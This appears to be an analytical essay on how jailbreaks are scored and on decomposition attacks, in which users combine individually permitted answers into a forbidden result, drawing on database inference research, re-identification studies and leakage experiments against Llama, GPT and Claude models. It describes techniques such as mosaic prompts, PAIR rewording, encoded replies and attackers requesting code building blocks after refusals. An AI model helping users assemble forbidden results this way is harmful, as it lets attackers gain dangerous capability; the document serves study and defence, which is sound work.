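BV and BM are the shares of AI companies and of models that the jailbreak affects, RT is the share of forbidden subjects it works for, and FD measures the fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 out of 10 if it affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works for 2 of 3 subjects, and has 80% fidelity. The score would be the same if every answer were available in an encyclopedia. The score is a good measure of how well a technique defeats safeguards, which is useful to the people who build them, but it doesn't measure how much the technique helps an attacker.

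*Explained*, by Kumari, reports that Microsoft recommends a third approach, judging the severity of an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access to data or triggered automated actions. This avoids estimating what an attacker could have done without the jailbreak. But consequences only become visible after an attack, so they can't help a developer who has a new jailbreak report and must decide what to do before one happens.

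### Who decides what counts as a gain

Capability gain is the most important score and the hardest to verify. An outsider can check how many tasks a jailbreak works for by trying it, but scoring capability gain requires deciding which other tools count, whether attackers have them, and how well they perform the same task. To illustrate the Forum's scale, Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps overload a website with traffic. The model adds little, because people can already buy such attacks from criminals. But an attacker who doesn't know where to buy one, or doesn't trust the seller, may still gain something from the model.

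Developers have reasons to choose a generous baseline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and that a company damages its own reputation when it admits to a severe one. They report that a flaw one developer puts in its top category might hardly concern another. A published scale helps with this, and they support Anthropic's draft, but they also want an independent body to do the grading and similar scales for other catastrophic risks.

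The Fable 5 case shows why independence matters. By Anthropic's own evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and so be rated CJS-0, the lowest rating on a scale that Anthropic drafted after the dispute. That rating may well be right. The Forum later adopted the same principle, and Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is the kind of evidence needed for the score. But Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, so the Forum's agreement is weaker support than an outside body's would be. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

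### Gains made without a jailbreak

Both scales begin with a report that someone has bypassed a safeguard. If the developer allows every answer a user receives, there is no jailbreak to rate, however much the user has gained.

Anthropic considers uplift when it decides what to allow. Its classifiers for Fable 5 aim to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. In principle, Anthropic allows the discovery of vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find, though the classifiers' safety margin still blocks many such requests. This rule is sensible for a single request, but uplift can accumulate over a project. Someone restoring an old house might ask two hundred questions about damp, wiring and roof timbers, each of which a library could answer. If the answers come in seconds and fit the house, the person may finish in a month work that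 would otherwise take a year.

Anthropic's draft comes closest to covering this by letting assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if it becomes more dangerous when combined with other known ones, but this still requires at least one jailbreak. Kumari counts breaking a request into smaller steps as jailbreaking, and a developer who agreed could try to score a whole series of questions. The developer would first have to notice the series and decide which safeguard the user had bypassed.

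The limitation is understandable in a tool for sorting reports of broken safeguards, but measuring capability gain doesn't require a jailbreak. Hong and colleagues compared what people managed to do with and without language models, and that comparison would show a gain whether the useful answers were forbidden or allowed.

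## Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden result

A user could ask several questions that the rules allow and work out the forbidden result from the replies. Premise 5, that a refusal keeps the knowledge from the user, leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the forbidden answer is the only way to get that knowledge out of the model. No safeguard fails when a user does this, so the standard test doesn't count it.

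### Permitted answers and dual-use questions

A permitted answer is one that the developer's rules allow when it is considered by itself. A dual-use question is one whose answer has ordinary uses but could also serve a harmful purpose. Glukhov, Han and colleagues call such questions "dual-intent" in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024). For example, customers who want to keep their accounts safe might ask how a bank checks a caller's identity, but so might someone who hopes to impersonate them. Developers permit answers to most dual-use questions because most people who ask them have ordinary reasons.

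The chatbot that must never reveal the culprit in a crime novel can illustrate how permitted answers add up to a forbidden result. Suppose the suspects are a butler, a cook, a doctor, a gardener, a niece and a solicitor. Readers can learn from the free sample chapter that the killer was left-handed and struck inside the house at midnight, and from the sequel's blurb that the killer is in prison throughout that book. A reader asks the chatbot who the culprit is, and it refuses to answer. The reader then asks three other questions.

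| Question | Permitted answer | Suspects who remain |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in the house at midnight? | The butler, the cook, the doctor and the niece | The butler, the cook, the doctor and the niece |
| Which characters are left-handed? | The doctor, the gardener and the niece | The doctor and the niece |
| Who attends the wedding in the sequel? | The cook, the niece and the solicitor | The doctor |

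Someone who had only lost track of the characters might ask any of these questions, and no single answer identifies the culprit. The attack success rate against the chatbot for this novel is therefore 0%, even though the reader has worked out the ending by combining the answers.

### The argument, premise by premise

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, made this into a general argument. They use "censorship" for any method by which a provider checks a model's inputs or outputs against a set of rules. If P is the set of permitted texts, the rule f treats a text x as follows:

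f(x) = x if x is in P; otherwise f(x) = a substitute text from P, such as a refusal

The argument has four premises:

1. Knowledge is compositional. A complex text w consists of simpler parts e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that joins them, so w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).
2. The rule judges each text alone.
3. Separate conversations share no memory, so a rule applied in one of them has no access to the parts that the user obtained in the others, or to S.
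4. The user can combine the answers.

Therefore, no rule about single texts can guarantee that the user won't obtain the forbidden result. In the crime novel, w is "the doctor did it", the parts are the three lists of names, and S is the instruction to keep only the suspects who fit every clue. The rule f correctly passes all three lists unchanged.

Glukhov and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that anyone can break a text down into letters, and a model that could not output letters would be useless. But as they concede, a reader who gets the letters of "doctor" one by one learns nothing, because putting them in order requires already knowing the word. The argument therefore matters only where a forbidden subject has parts small enough for the rules to permit and large enough for the user to learn something new from them. Logic alone can't show that a given subject has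 such parts.

The conclusion is also about whether a rule can guarantee that no user obtains a forbidden result. A rule might withhold nearly every such result from nearly every user and still not provide that guarantee, since one exception breaks it. *LLM Censorship* contains separate theorems about the limits of judging single texts, but the compositional argument doesn't depend on them.

The technique is usually called decomposition, but Glukhov and colleagues call their version "mosaic prompts" and credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea. In his fiction, robots must obey a law against harming people, but several robots can together poison someone if each carries out a step that looks innocent to it.

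### The same problem in databases

Computer scientists were working on a version of this problem in the 1970s. A statistical database, such as a census, holds confidential records about individuals but answers questions only about groups. *Data Security*, a survey from that period by Denning and Denning, distinguishes access controls, which regulate which data a user may read or change, from inference controls, which are meant to stop a user from deducing confidential facts by comparing the answers to a series of permitted questions. Refusal training and output classifiers resemble access controls because they determine whether a user may have a particular text.

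Denning and Schlorer named this the "inference problem" in their 1983 article *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*. In their example, an engineering department has one female professor, so anyone who knows the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men can find hers by subtraction.

Refusing to answer questions about very small groups does not solve the problem, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* in 1979. They invented a college with 12 employees, one of whom, Dodd, is its only female professor of computer science. The system gives totals only for groups of 2 to 10 people. Without the upper limit, a user could find Dodd's salary by subtracting the total for the other 11 employees from the total for all 12. The system refuses a direct question about Dodd's salary, but it answers two other questions that together reveal it.

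| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except professors of computer science | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference: Dodd | 1 | $15,000 |

Both groups are well within the limits, and a university might want either total for an ordinary report on pay.

This method requires a suitable pair of groups for each person. Denning and colleagues described a "general tracker", a single group that lets a user work out the answer to any question the system declines. In the invented college, the group of all men is a general tracker. The men together earn $104,000, and the men plus any female professors of computer science earn $119,000, which again leaves $15,000 for Dodd. Almost every database has a general tracker, and finding one is usually easy. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without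 protecting individual records.

*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) gives an example in which finding one person's contribution takes more than a single subtraction. Nine people have contributed to political parties, and the database gives only 12 totals, each for a group of three who share a characteristic, such as an industry or a region. The sugar industry gave $120,000 and the Northeast $90,000. Two people belong to both groups, so the remaining sugar contributor must have given $30,000 more than the remaining north-easterner. By using the other totals as well, a user can calculate what all nine people gave, including $60,000 from that north-easterner. Dobkin and colleagues concluded that whether to answer a question has to depend on what the user has learned from earlier ones.

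The rule in *LLM Censorship* is what Denning and Schlorer call "memoryless", because it keeps no record of earlier questions. They recall that until the late 1970s, most research on inference had found that every control researchers could think of was easy to get around, withheld too much or took too much computation. By 1983 they were more hopeful, and thought that combining simple restrictions with small deliberate errors in the answers could be good enough for many purposes.

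The comparison with language models is close but not exact. A database designer can list the secret numbers in advance and knows the arithmetic that could reveal them. The developer of a language model has no such list and no formula for telling when four paragraphs add up to a forbidden one. This makes the task harder for both the developer and the user. A user who subtracts one correct total from another can be certain of the result, but a user who combines four paragraphs may misunderstand one of them and never notice.

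### Re-identifying anonymous records

In the database examples, every part comes from one system. Research on anonymised records shows that the parts can also come from different organisations, none of which has released anything that looks sensitive.

Many US states collected hospital records and passed on versions without names or addresses. Some of these versions still included each patient's ZIP code, gender and date of birth. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list included the same three details along with each voter's name, so anyone with both files could match names to diagnoses. Two genders, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birthdays gave 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters, so many voters would have had a unique combination. The best-known person identified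 this way was William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, as Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* recounts.

Sweeney calls such a combination of details a quasi-identifier. From the 1990 census, she estimated that ZIP code, gender and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and found 63%. When Sweeney replaced the ZIP code with the less precise county, the share fell from 87% to 18%, but a researcher studying, say, asthma near a particular road would have lost the location detail they needed.

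Film ratings can also identify people, though they are less recognisable as personal details than ZIP codes and birthdays. Netflix had published the anonymous ratings of 500,000 subscribers. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) compared these with reviews on the Internet Movie Database, found the records of known users and could infer their apparent political preferences. A list of sensitive details drawn up in advance would probably not have included film ratings.

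These cases show that re-identification is possible, but not how often anyone does it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls Sweeney's work important but denies that it is an indictment of removing names in general. Similar caution applies to language models, because one example of permitted answers adding up to a forbidden result is little evidence of how many users could do the same for a subject that matters.

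### Multi-turn jailbreaks and disguised requests

Multi-turn jailbreaks and split or disguised requests are easy to confuse with decomposition because they also involve parts, and some of their text looks harmless. In a split or disguised request, the user sends the forbidden request in a form that a filter may not recognise, and the model reconstructs it and answers. Both kinds of jailbreak differ from decomposition in what the model finally writes.

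| | Multi-turn jailbreak | Split or disguised request | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sends | Messages that lead up to a forbidden request | One forbidden request in an altered form | Separate questions that the rules allow |
| Where the parts come together | In the conversation | In the model | With the user |
| Does the model write a forbidden answer? | Yes, usually near the end | Yes | No |
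| Could a classifier that checks single answers catch it? | In principle | In principle, if it can read the answer | No |

In a multi-turn jailbreak of the crime-novel chatbot, the early replies may be harmless, but the last one breaks the publisher's rule by naming the doctor. A good enough classifier would block that reply even if it were given none of the earlier ones.

*LLM Censorship* discusses the case in which the user has the model write its answer in a code. A classifier that can't decode the reply can't tell that it contains a forbidden answer, but anyone who deciphered it would find the culprit's name. With decomposition, none of the three replies about the suspects would break the rule, even if a person decoded, translated and studied each one for as long as they liked.

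If the user puts the three lists back into the chatbot and asks it to work out who is left, its reply will name the doctor. That reply is forbidden, and a classifier has another chance to block it. The classifier doesn't get that chance if the user does the last step on paper.

### Requests with nothing abnormal in them

Token-level and prompt-level attacks both alter a request that the model would refuse. In decomposition, the user doesn't need to send that request in any form and instead asks other questions, which the model would answer unaltered.

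Such questions don't fit the token-level family, since nobody has searched for them token by token and a perplexity filter wouldn't flag them. They don't fit the prompt-level family either, because although they are readable, their framing isn't misleading. "Which characters are left-handed?" is just a question about who is left-handed. If the family included it, it would also have to include the same question from a reader who only wanted to know, and a developer could no longer use the category to tell attacks from ordinary use.

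*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* therefore classifies attackers by their goals rather than their prompts. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, while an inferential adversary wants to learn something forbidden from the model's answers, whether or not any answer is itself forbidden. A model could resist every security adversary and still help an inferential one, so Glukhov and colleagues argue that robustness, meaning resistance to manipulated prompts, is "fundamentally insufficient" for safety. They measure an attack's success by how much more confident the attacker becomes in the forbidden conclusion, which accounts for what the attacker already knew.

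Studies from 2025 and 2026 report high success rates for this method against current commercial models. *The Trojan Knowledge*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a rate of over 95%.

### How far the premises hold

The premises that a rule judges each text alone and that conversations share no memory fit a classifier that reads one answer at a time, but they do not fit everything that developers do. A model may start each conversation afresh while its provider keeps records of the account and looks for patterns in them. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues did not study "global" methods, which consider several sources of information at once, though they expected mosaic prompts to work against these too.

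A provider's records also cover only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of its products, notes that threat actors may use different AI models for different parts of an operation. In that case, each company doesn't know what other information its model's answers will be combined with.

#### The user's expertise

The premise that the user can combine the answers is the most demanding of the four. According to *LLM Censorship*, the user has to know the structure S and which permitted questions will produce the right parts. In the crime novel this takes no skill, but for someone building a mechanical clock from separate explanations of springs, gears and escapements, most of the difficulty would be in fitting the parts together.

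The database research shows how much can depend on prior knowledge. Suppose a user knows only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department, and not that she is a professor. The department has two women, so the user can learn that one of them earns $15,000 but can't tell which. Dobkin and colleagues calculated how prior knowledge reduces the work. If every total covers exactly k people, no two totals have more than r people in common, and the user already knows l of the individual values, then discovering a new value takes at least

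1 + (k − l − 1) / r

questions. With totals for 10 people and at most one person in common, a user who knows nothing beforehand needs at least 10 questions. A user who already knows five of the values might need only 5.

Knowing which question to ask is different from knowing the answer, so it is only partly true that the people best able to use decomposition are those who need it least. An experienced clockmaker who has never worked on a French carriage clock can list exactly what she needs to find out about it. She could gain a lot from permitted answers, while a beginner with the same access might not know where to start.

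Users may also come to need less expertise. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a user might learn the structure from the model itself, and a second language model could choose the questions. This would be roughly similar to the effect of the general tracker on databases, where one simple method replaced the need for detailed knowledge of each person.

#### Parts that are already public

If every part is in a textbook, premise 3 fails and the model has added little. This objection is stronger for permitted answers than for forbidden ones, because developers tend to permit what is widely known.

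The re-identification research is a partial reply, because it shows that public information can contribute to a harm it could not cause alone. Anyone could buy the voter list for $20, and it became dangerous only when combined with the hospital records. But those records contained diagnoses, which weren't available elsewhere. If all the parts really are public and easy to find, the model can still contribute speed, selection and an explanation at the user's level. How much this helps depends on the subject. The restorer of the old house might save months, while someone who needs three facts from one chapter would save an afternoon.

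#### A difficult final step

A user who has all the information may still fail at the end, because the final step might be practical, as it was for the novices in the laboratory trial. This is a good reason to doubt that permitted answers lead straight to harm, but it applies equally to jailbroken answers, so it doesn't support the idea that the refusal kept the user from succeeding.

The final step might instead be a piece of reasoning. Suppose the crime novel's clues fit together only if the reader notices that two chapters take place in different time zones. A reader who has every relevant fact from the chatbot may still accuse the wrong character, so a chatbot that refuses to do this reasoning does withhold something. Premise 5 is therefore more plausible for subjects where combining the parts is harder than finding them, provided that no other tool will combine them for the user.

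#### The cheaper route

An attacker might also have no reason to ask separate questions. Directly asking a weakly protected model such as Grok 4.5, or an open-weight model without its safeguards, would be quicker and leave less room for mistakes in combining answers.

This objection is strong while weakly protected models are about as capable as the best ones. It is weaker when an attacker wants something that only a well-protected model can do, because a direct request to that model faces the strongest classifiers. The direct route also isn't always more productive. In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues compared decomposition with PAIR on multiple-choice questions that a safety filter had flagged. Decomposition revealed more and, on average, set off the filters less often. Both attacks used small attacker models and only a few exchanges with the target, so the result may not hold for stronger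 attackers or newer safeguards.

There is also some evidence from real misuse. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests in the cyber operations it disrupted. It mostly saw "otherwise innocuous requests", whose results users probably applied elsewhere. In one case study from the same series, the model refused direct requests for malicious content from accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups, so the users typically asked for building blocks of code instead.

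So at least some attackers already turn to separate requests when a direct one fails. But OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these attackers new offensive capabilities, and the activity followed well-known patterns. This is the company's assessment of its own products, and it covers only the accounts it caught. People who asked for less conspicuous parts, or spread them over more accounts, would be less likely to be caught. On this evidence, attackers still got useful pieces of what they wanted after a direct request was refused, though the pieces OpenAI knew about were mostly things capable criminals could already make.

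## Measuring and limiting what a series of answers reveals

The crime-novel chatbot has an attack success rate of 0%, even though its reader worked out the culprit from three permitted lists. To measure what the reader gained, a test has to compare the reader's beliefs before and after the conversation. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* introduces a test of this kind and defines what a provider would have to guarantee to keep the gain small. Glukhov and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in July 2024 and presented a version with a larger experiment at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

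### Scoring the two kinds of attacker

A security adversary wants a particular forbidden output. If T is the set of outputs that the developer forbids in response to a request q, the attacker's score for an answer a is:

s(q, a) = 1 if a is in T, and 0 otherwise

The attack success rate is the average of this score over a list of requests. By this standard, a model is secure only if no input produces a 1. The attacker and the developer can both check the score, since they only have to look at the output.

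An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question q. Let A be the set of answers that would amount to forbidden knowledge, and h the record of everything the attacker asked and the model replied. The score is:

s(q, h) = the sum, over every a in A, of p(a | h, q) × log [p(a | h, q) / p(a | q)]

Here p(a | q) is how strongly the attacker believed a before the conversation, and p(a | h, q) is how strongly they believe it afterwards. The score can be high even if none of the model's replies is in T. But the score depends on the attacker's beliefs, which a developer can't observe.

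### Impermissible information leakage

If a question has only one correct answer, the sum has a single term, which Glukhov and colleagues call impermissible information leakage:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The table gives some examples with natural logarithms.

| Belief in the correct answer before | After | log(after / before) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
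| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −0.12 |

Multiplying by p_after gives the second row a higher score than the third. The logarithm alone would score them equally, because belief rises ninefold in both, even though the attacker ends up nearly sure of the answer in the second row and still thinks it is almost certainly wrong in the third. Glukhov and colleagues also considered comparing the attacker's accuracy before and after, but accuracy doesn't measure changes in confidence. An attacker who already leaned towards the right answer and is now certain of it would show no gain.

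In the crime novel, a reader who thinks all six suspects are equally likely starts with a belief of 1/6 that the doctor did it. The list of people in the house, by itself, leaves four suspects and leaks 0.10. The lists of left-handed characters and wedding guests, each by itself, leave three suspects and leak 0.23. The three leaks add up to 0.56, but the lists together leave only the doctor and leak 1.79. A developer who added up the leaks from separate answers would therefore count less than a third of the total.

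### Decomposition against PAIR

In their preprint, Glukhov and colleagues experimented with questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. They kept the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, flagged as unsafe. The target was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with filters on its inputs and outputs. The attacker was a much smaller model, either Mistral 7B or the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

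Each attack allowed at most six exchanges with the target. In the decomposition attack, the attacker model asked sub-questions in separate conversations. With PAIR, it kept rewording the original question to get the target to answer it. The attacker model then chose an option itself, and the researchers compared the probability it gave the correct option before and after the attack. They left out questions where the attacker model was almost certain of its choice at the start.

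| Subject and attacker model | Leakage: decomposition | Leakage: PAIR | p-value | Flags per attack: decomposition | Flags per attack: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Biology, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Chemistry, Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Chemistry, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

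If the logarithms are natural, a leakage of 0.95 corresponds to belief rising from 0.25 to about 0.81, and a leakage of 0.43 corresponds to it rising to about 0.55. Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, and the filters flagged it less often.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two attacks were equally good. The chemistry result with Mistral has a p-value of 0.317, so it could easily be chance. The biology result with Mistral would not pass a common correction for making four comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. The clear evidence therefore comes from the two comparisons with Llama, although the largest leak was with Mistral.

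The set-up was also hard for PAIR. A filter would block every question if the attacker asked it directly, and PAIR had six exchanges, whereas Chao and colleagues had allowed it up to 90 attempts per request. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR did worse because its prompt has to hide the question from the filter and still get a clear answer to it. Decomposition doesn't have this conflict, and the attacker can learn a little from every exchange.

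The published experiment was larger, with 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, three attacker models and four targets. Glukhov and colleagues again found that decomposition leaked more information on average and set off the filters less often. It was also faster, because it often needed fewer than six exchanges. Its advantage held on a target with additional refusal training and on one treated with RMU, an unlearning method. RMU had lowered that target's score on WMDP biology from 81.9% to 44.2%, so the sub-questions still got useful information from a model that could no longer answer many of the full questions.

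Decomposition often failed because the attacker model wrote poor sub-questions, for example by leaving out the computer code a sub-question was about. Some of the original questions were about a single fact and had no simpler parts, and for one of these the "sub-question" just repeated the original. If a filter missed a repeat like that, the answer to a direct request would count as a success for decomposition.

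Conversely, in one of PAIR's successes, the rewording made the request harmless, so the filters passed both the request and the reply, and the attacker model still inferred the right option. The experiment therefore compares two ways of searching for information, and only roughly compares jailbreaks with permitted answers.

#### What the answer options give away

An attacker in this experiment has four options and can base its questions on them. In one successful decomposition, the attacker model asked about three of the four options, one at a time. A person with the same goal but no list would first have to think of the candidates. The chatbot's reader had a similar advantage, knowing that the culprit was one of six people. The leakage scores therefore probably overstate what the same model could learn about an open-ended question.

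They also measure only belief in an answer, so showing uplift would still require a test of practical ability, like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices.

### Confidence without knowledge

A small language model is a doubtful stand-in for a person because it knows different things and may become confident without good reason. The leakage formula works best for an attacker who becomes more confident only when the evidence justifies it. Suppose an attacker model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, reads the target's replies, and then becomes certain of one option at random. A quarter of the time it will be right and score 1.39. Otherwise it will give the correct answer a probability of zero and score zero. Its average score is 0.35, although it has learned nothing.

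Three of the four PAIR averages in the preprint are below 0.35. Decomposition's 0.95 in biology is well above that, but a model that starts out confidently wrong can score more than 0.35 by chance, so even the 0.95 is hard to interpret alone. Comparing the attacks is more reliable because the same attacker models read the replies in both.

The published version adds a count that doesn't depend on confidence. Glukhov and colleagues counted the questions that the attacker model answered incorrectly before the attack and correctly afterwards, and decomposition did better on this measure too. The count leaves out questions on which the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which a simple comparison of accuracy before and after would include.

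Researchers who study information leaks in computer systems have found a related problem. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) discusses a program with a secret that is 00, 10 or 11. The attacker initially assigns a probability of 7/8 to 00 and 1/16 to each of the other two. The program's output then rules out 00. The attacker has learned that the secret begins with 1, but the two remaining values are equally likely, so a standard measure of uncertainty rises from 0.67 to 1 bit. If leakage is defined as the drop in uncertainty, the program has leaked a negative amount.

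Soares and colleagues trace such results to using the attacker's belief both to predict the attacker's guess and to judge whether that guess is good. They instead judge the guess against a separate baseline, as close to the truth as the analyst can get. This extends a proposal by Clarkson and colleagues. Impermissible information leakage already does part of this, because it tracks belief in the correct answer. If the secret were 10, belief in it would have risen from 1/16 to 1/2, a leakage of 1.04. But the formula still multiplies by the attacker's own confidence, so a model that guesses confidently can score well.

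### Later tests and other measures

A leak matters little if the attacker could have asked the question directly. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. The earlier experiment's filters had treated some of those questions as forbidden, but Anthropic's models evidently did not.

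Brown and colleagues therefore generated 4,800 harder and more harmful variants of WMDP questions. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, models with strict safety training refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Fifty biology questions survived. (Agreement between models is not proof that an answer is correct.) Their measure compares the attack with what the attacker's own weak model can do:

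uplift = share of questions answered correctly with the attack − share the weak model answers correctly alone

This measure includes a baseline, as impermissible information leakage does, but it counts correct answers and ignores confidence. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with each method. PAIR and decomposition could each make up to twelve calls to the target model per question.

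| Target | Direct request | PAIR | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 62.7 | 52.8 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 64.7 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.0 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 |

Decomposition did better than PAIR on four target models and worse on three, so the earlier result doesn't hold for every model. Its lead was by far the largest on GPT-5, which refused nearly all the direct requests.

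Some of that lead comes from the scoring, which counts a refusal as a wrong answer. That is why PAIR's 13.3% is lower than the 25% that random guessing would give if the questions have four options, as in WMDP. If all of PAIR's failures on GPT-5 were refusals, an attacker who guessed after each one would get about 35%, and decomposition's lead would shrink from 32 points to about 10. Glukhov and colleagues avoided this problem by having the attacker model choose an option after each type of attack.

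GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions that the attacker model wrote, even though decomposition is supposed to rely on permitted answers.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, propose a measure that doesn't involve the attacker's beliefs. If x₁ to x_k are the model's answers, C is whatever combines them and F is the set of forbidden results, then:

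risk = the probability that C(x₁, …, x_k) is in F

A researcher can estimate this without knowing what the attacker believed beforehand. But the risk is just as high if C could have produced the forbidden result without the model's help, so the measure can't show what the model added.

In Liao and colleagues' main experiment, a version of Qwen 2.5 with its refusals removed wrote five sub-questions for each of 600 harmful goals and combined the target model's replies. Only the target model varied. Four language models judged which of two combined results would help more with the goal. Within two families of open-weight models, larger targets tended to give more useful results. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19.2% of the sub-questions, the highest rate of any target, but its results were still competitive. No human experts checked the judges, and some pairs of judges agreed poorly.

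Liao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why better models might carry more of this risk. They compare a model with an ideal one that has learned its training data perfectly. If Δ is how much worse the model is than the ideal one at predicting a whole answer, their risks over k answers differ by at most √(kΔ/2). For five answers and Δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.5. At Δ = 0.4 it reaches 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For a 200-token answer, a shortfall of only 0.002 per token is enough to make Δ = 0.4. The theorem shows how improving a model could bring its risk closer to the ideal model's, but it is unlikely to predict how close for realistic answers.

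*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses information theory to estimate how many queries an attack needs. If each reply reveals I bits about what the attacker wants to know, and the attacker accepts a failure probability of ε, the minimum is log₂(1/ε) / I. With a 5% chance of failure, that is about 43 queries at 0.1 bits per reply and 5 queries at 1 bit. The formula also applies to security adversaries, because the attacker may only want to know whether a jailbreak has worked.

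### A limit on expected leakage

Glukhov and colleagues define what a safeguard must guarantee in advance to limit leaks. Their measure, expected leakage, is the average leakage across all the replies that the model and its safeguards might return, weighted by each reply's probability. They call a safeguard an information censorship mechanism if it keeps expected leakage at or below a limit ε, whatever the attacker asks and whichever prior beliefs, from a specified set, the attacker holds.

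Separate conversations share no memory, so the simplest version applies the limit to each answer alone. For k answers, Glukhov and colleagues give this bound:

total expected leakage ≤ kε + D

If the answers are independent of one another once the forbidden conclusion is fixed, D is zero and the total leak is at most the sum of the individual leaks. With a limit of 0.05 per answer, 20 such answers could leak 1.0 in total, more than the leak that corresponds to a rise in belief from 0.25 to 0.80. To keep the total for 20 answers at 0.05, a provider would have to limit each one to 0.0025.

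D covers answers that reveal more together than separately. Suppose a reader of another crime novel thinks there is a 25% chance that the doctor is guilty, and knows that he is guilty if a letter and its envelope are the same colour and innocent if they are not. Each is either blue or white, and the reader has no idea which. Neither colour alone reveals anything about the doctor's guilt, but together they show whether he is guilty. There is a 25% chance that the colours match, in which case belief in his guilt rises from 0.25 to 1 and the leakage is 1.39. Otherwise the leakage is zero, so the expected leakage is 0.35.

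This example shows that the bound is not quite right. Each answer alone leaks nothing, so ε can be as small as the provider likes. D is 0.17, half the actual leak. The error is in the last step of the proof, which sums over all conclusions even though the leakage measure counts only forbidden ones.

The bound does hold for ordinary mutual information, which also counts what the reader learns about the doctor's innocence. By that measure, the two answers reveal 0.56, and D is 0.69. A provider could restore the guarantee by limiting everything an answer reveals about the forbidden question, including permitted conclusions. That limit would be stricter, and the provider would still need to know D, which depends on how answers to different questions combine.

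### Randomised response and its cost

Glukhov and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with a mechanism based on randomised response, a survey technique in which chance partly determines the reply, so that nobody can be sure what it reveals about the person who gave it. In their version, the provider returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. If the most revealing answer would leak L without the mechanism, and a blank leaks nothing, then:

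expected leakage ≤ t × L + (1 − t) × 0 = tL

To keep this at or below ε, the provider sets t = ε / L, or t = 1 if L is already within the limit. With a limit of 0.05 and a worst case of 0.93, t is 0.05 / 0.93, or about 0.054. Users would get a real answer about 5% of the time.

The same calculation gives the loss to ordinary users. If a real answer is worth U to a user and a blank is worth nothing, the expected value under the mechanism is tU, so the user keeps a fraction t of the model's usefulness, about 5%. To hold the total for 20 independent answers at 0.05, the provider could return a real answer only once in 372 requests.

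Because the mechanism works like a lottery, a limit on the average still lets roughly one attacker in nineteen get the full answer at the first attempt. Someone who could ask the same question 20 times would have about a 67% chance of getting the full answer at least once. The provider would therefore have to limit the number of questions each person can ask, even across several accounts.

A provider could spare most users by applying the mechanism only to sensitive questions. But it would need a way to recognise them, and many dual-use questions look ordinary. The mechanism would also burden people with ordinary reasons to ask such questions, like bank customers who want to know how their bank checks a caller's identity.

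The trade-off isn't specific to randomised response. Glukhov and colleagues derive a limit on what an ordinary user can learn from a single answer under any mechanism that meets the guarantee:

user's gain ≤ ε + H + G

H is how uncertain someone who already knew the answer to the forbidden question would still be about the answer to the user's question. G is how much the reply reveals about permitted conclusions, such as a suspect's innocence. The limit has to hold for every forbidden question and every prior belief in the set, so the lowest value applies.

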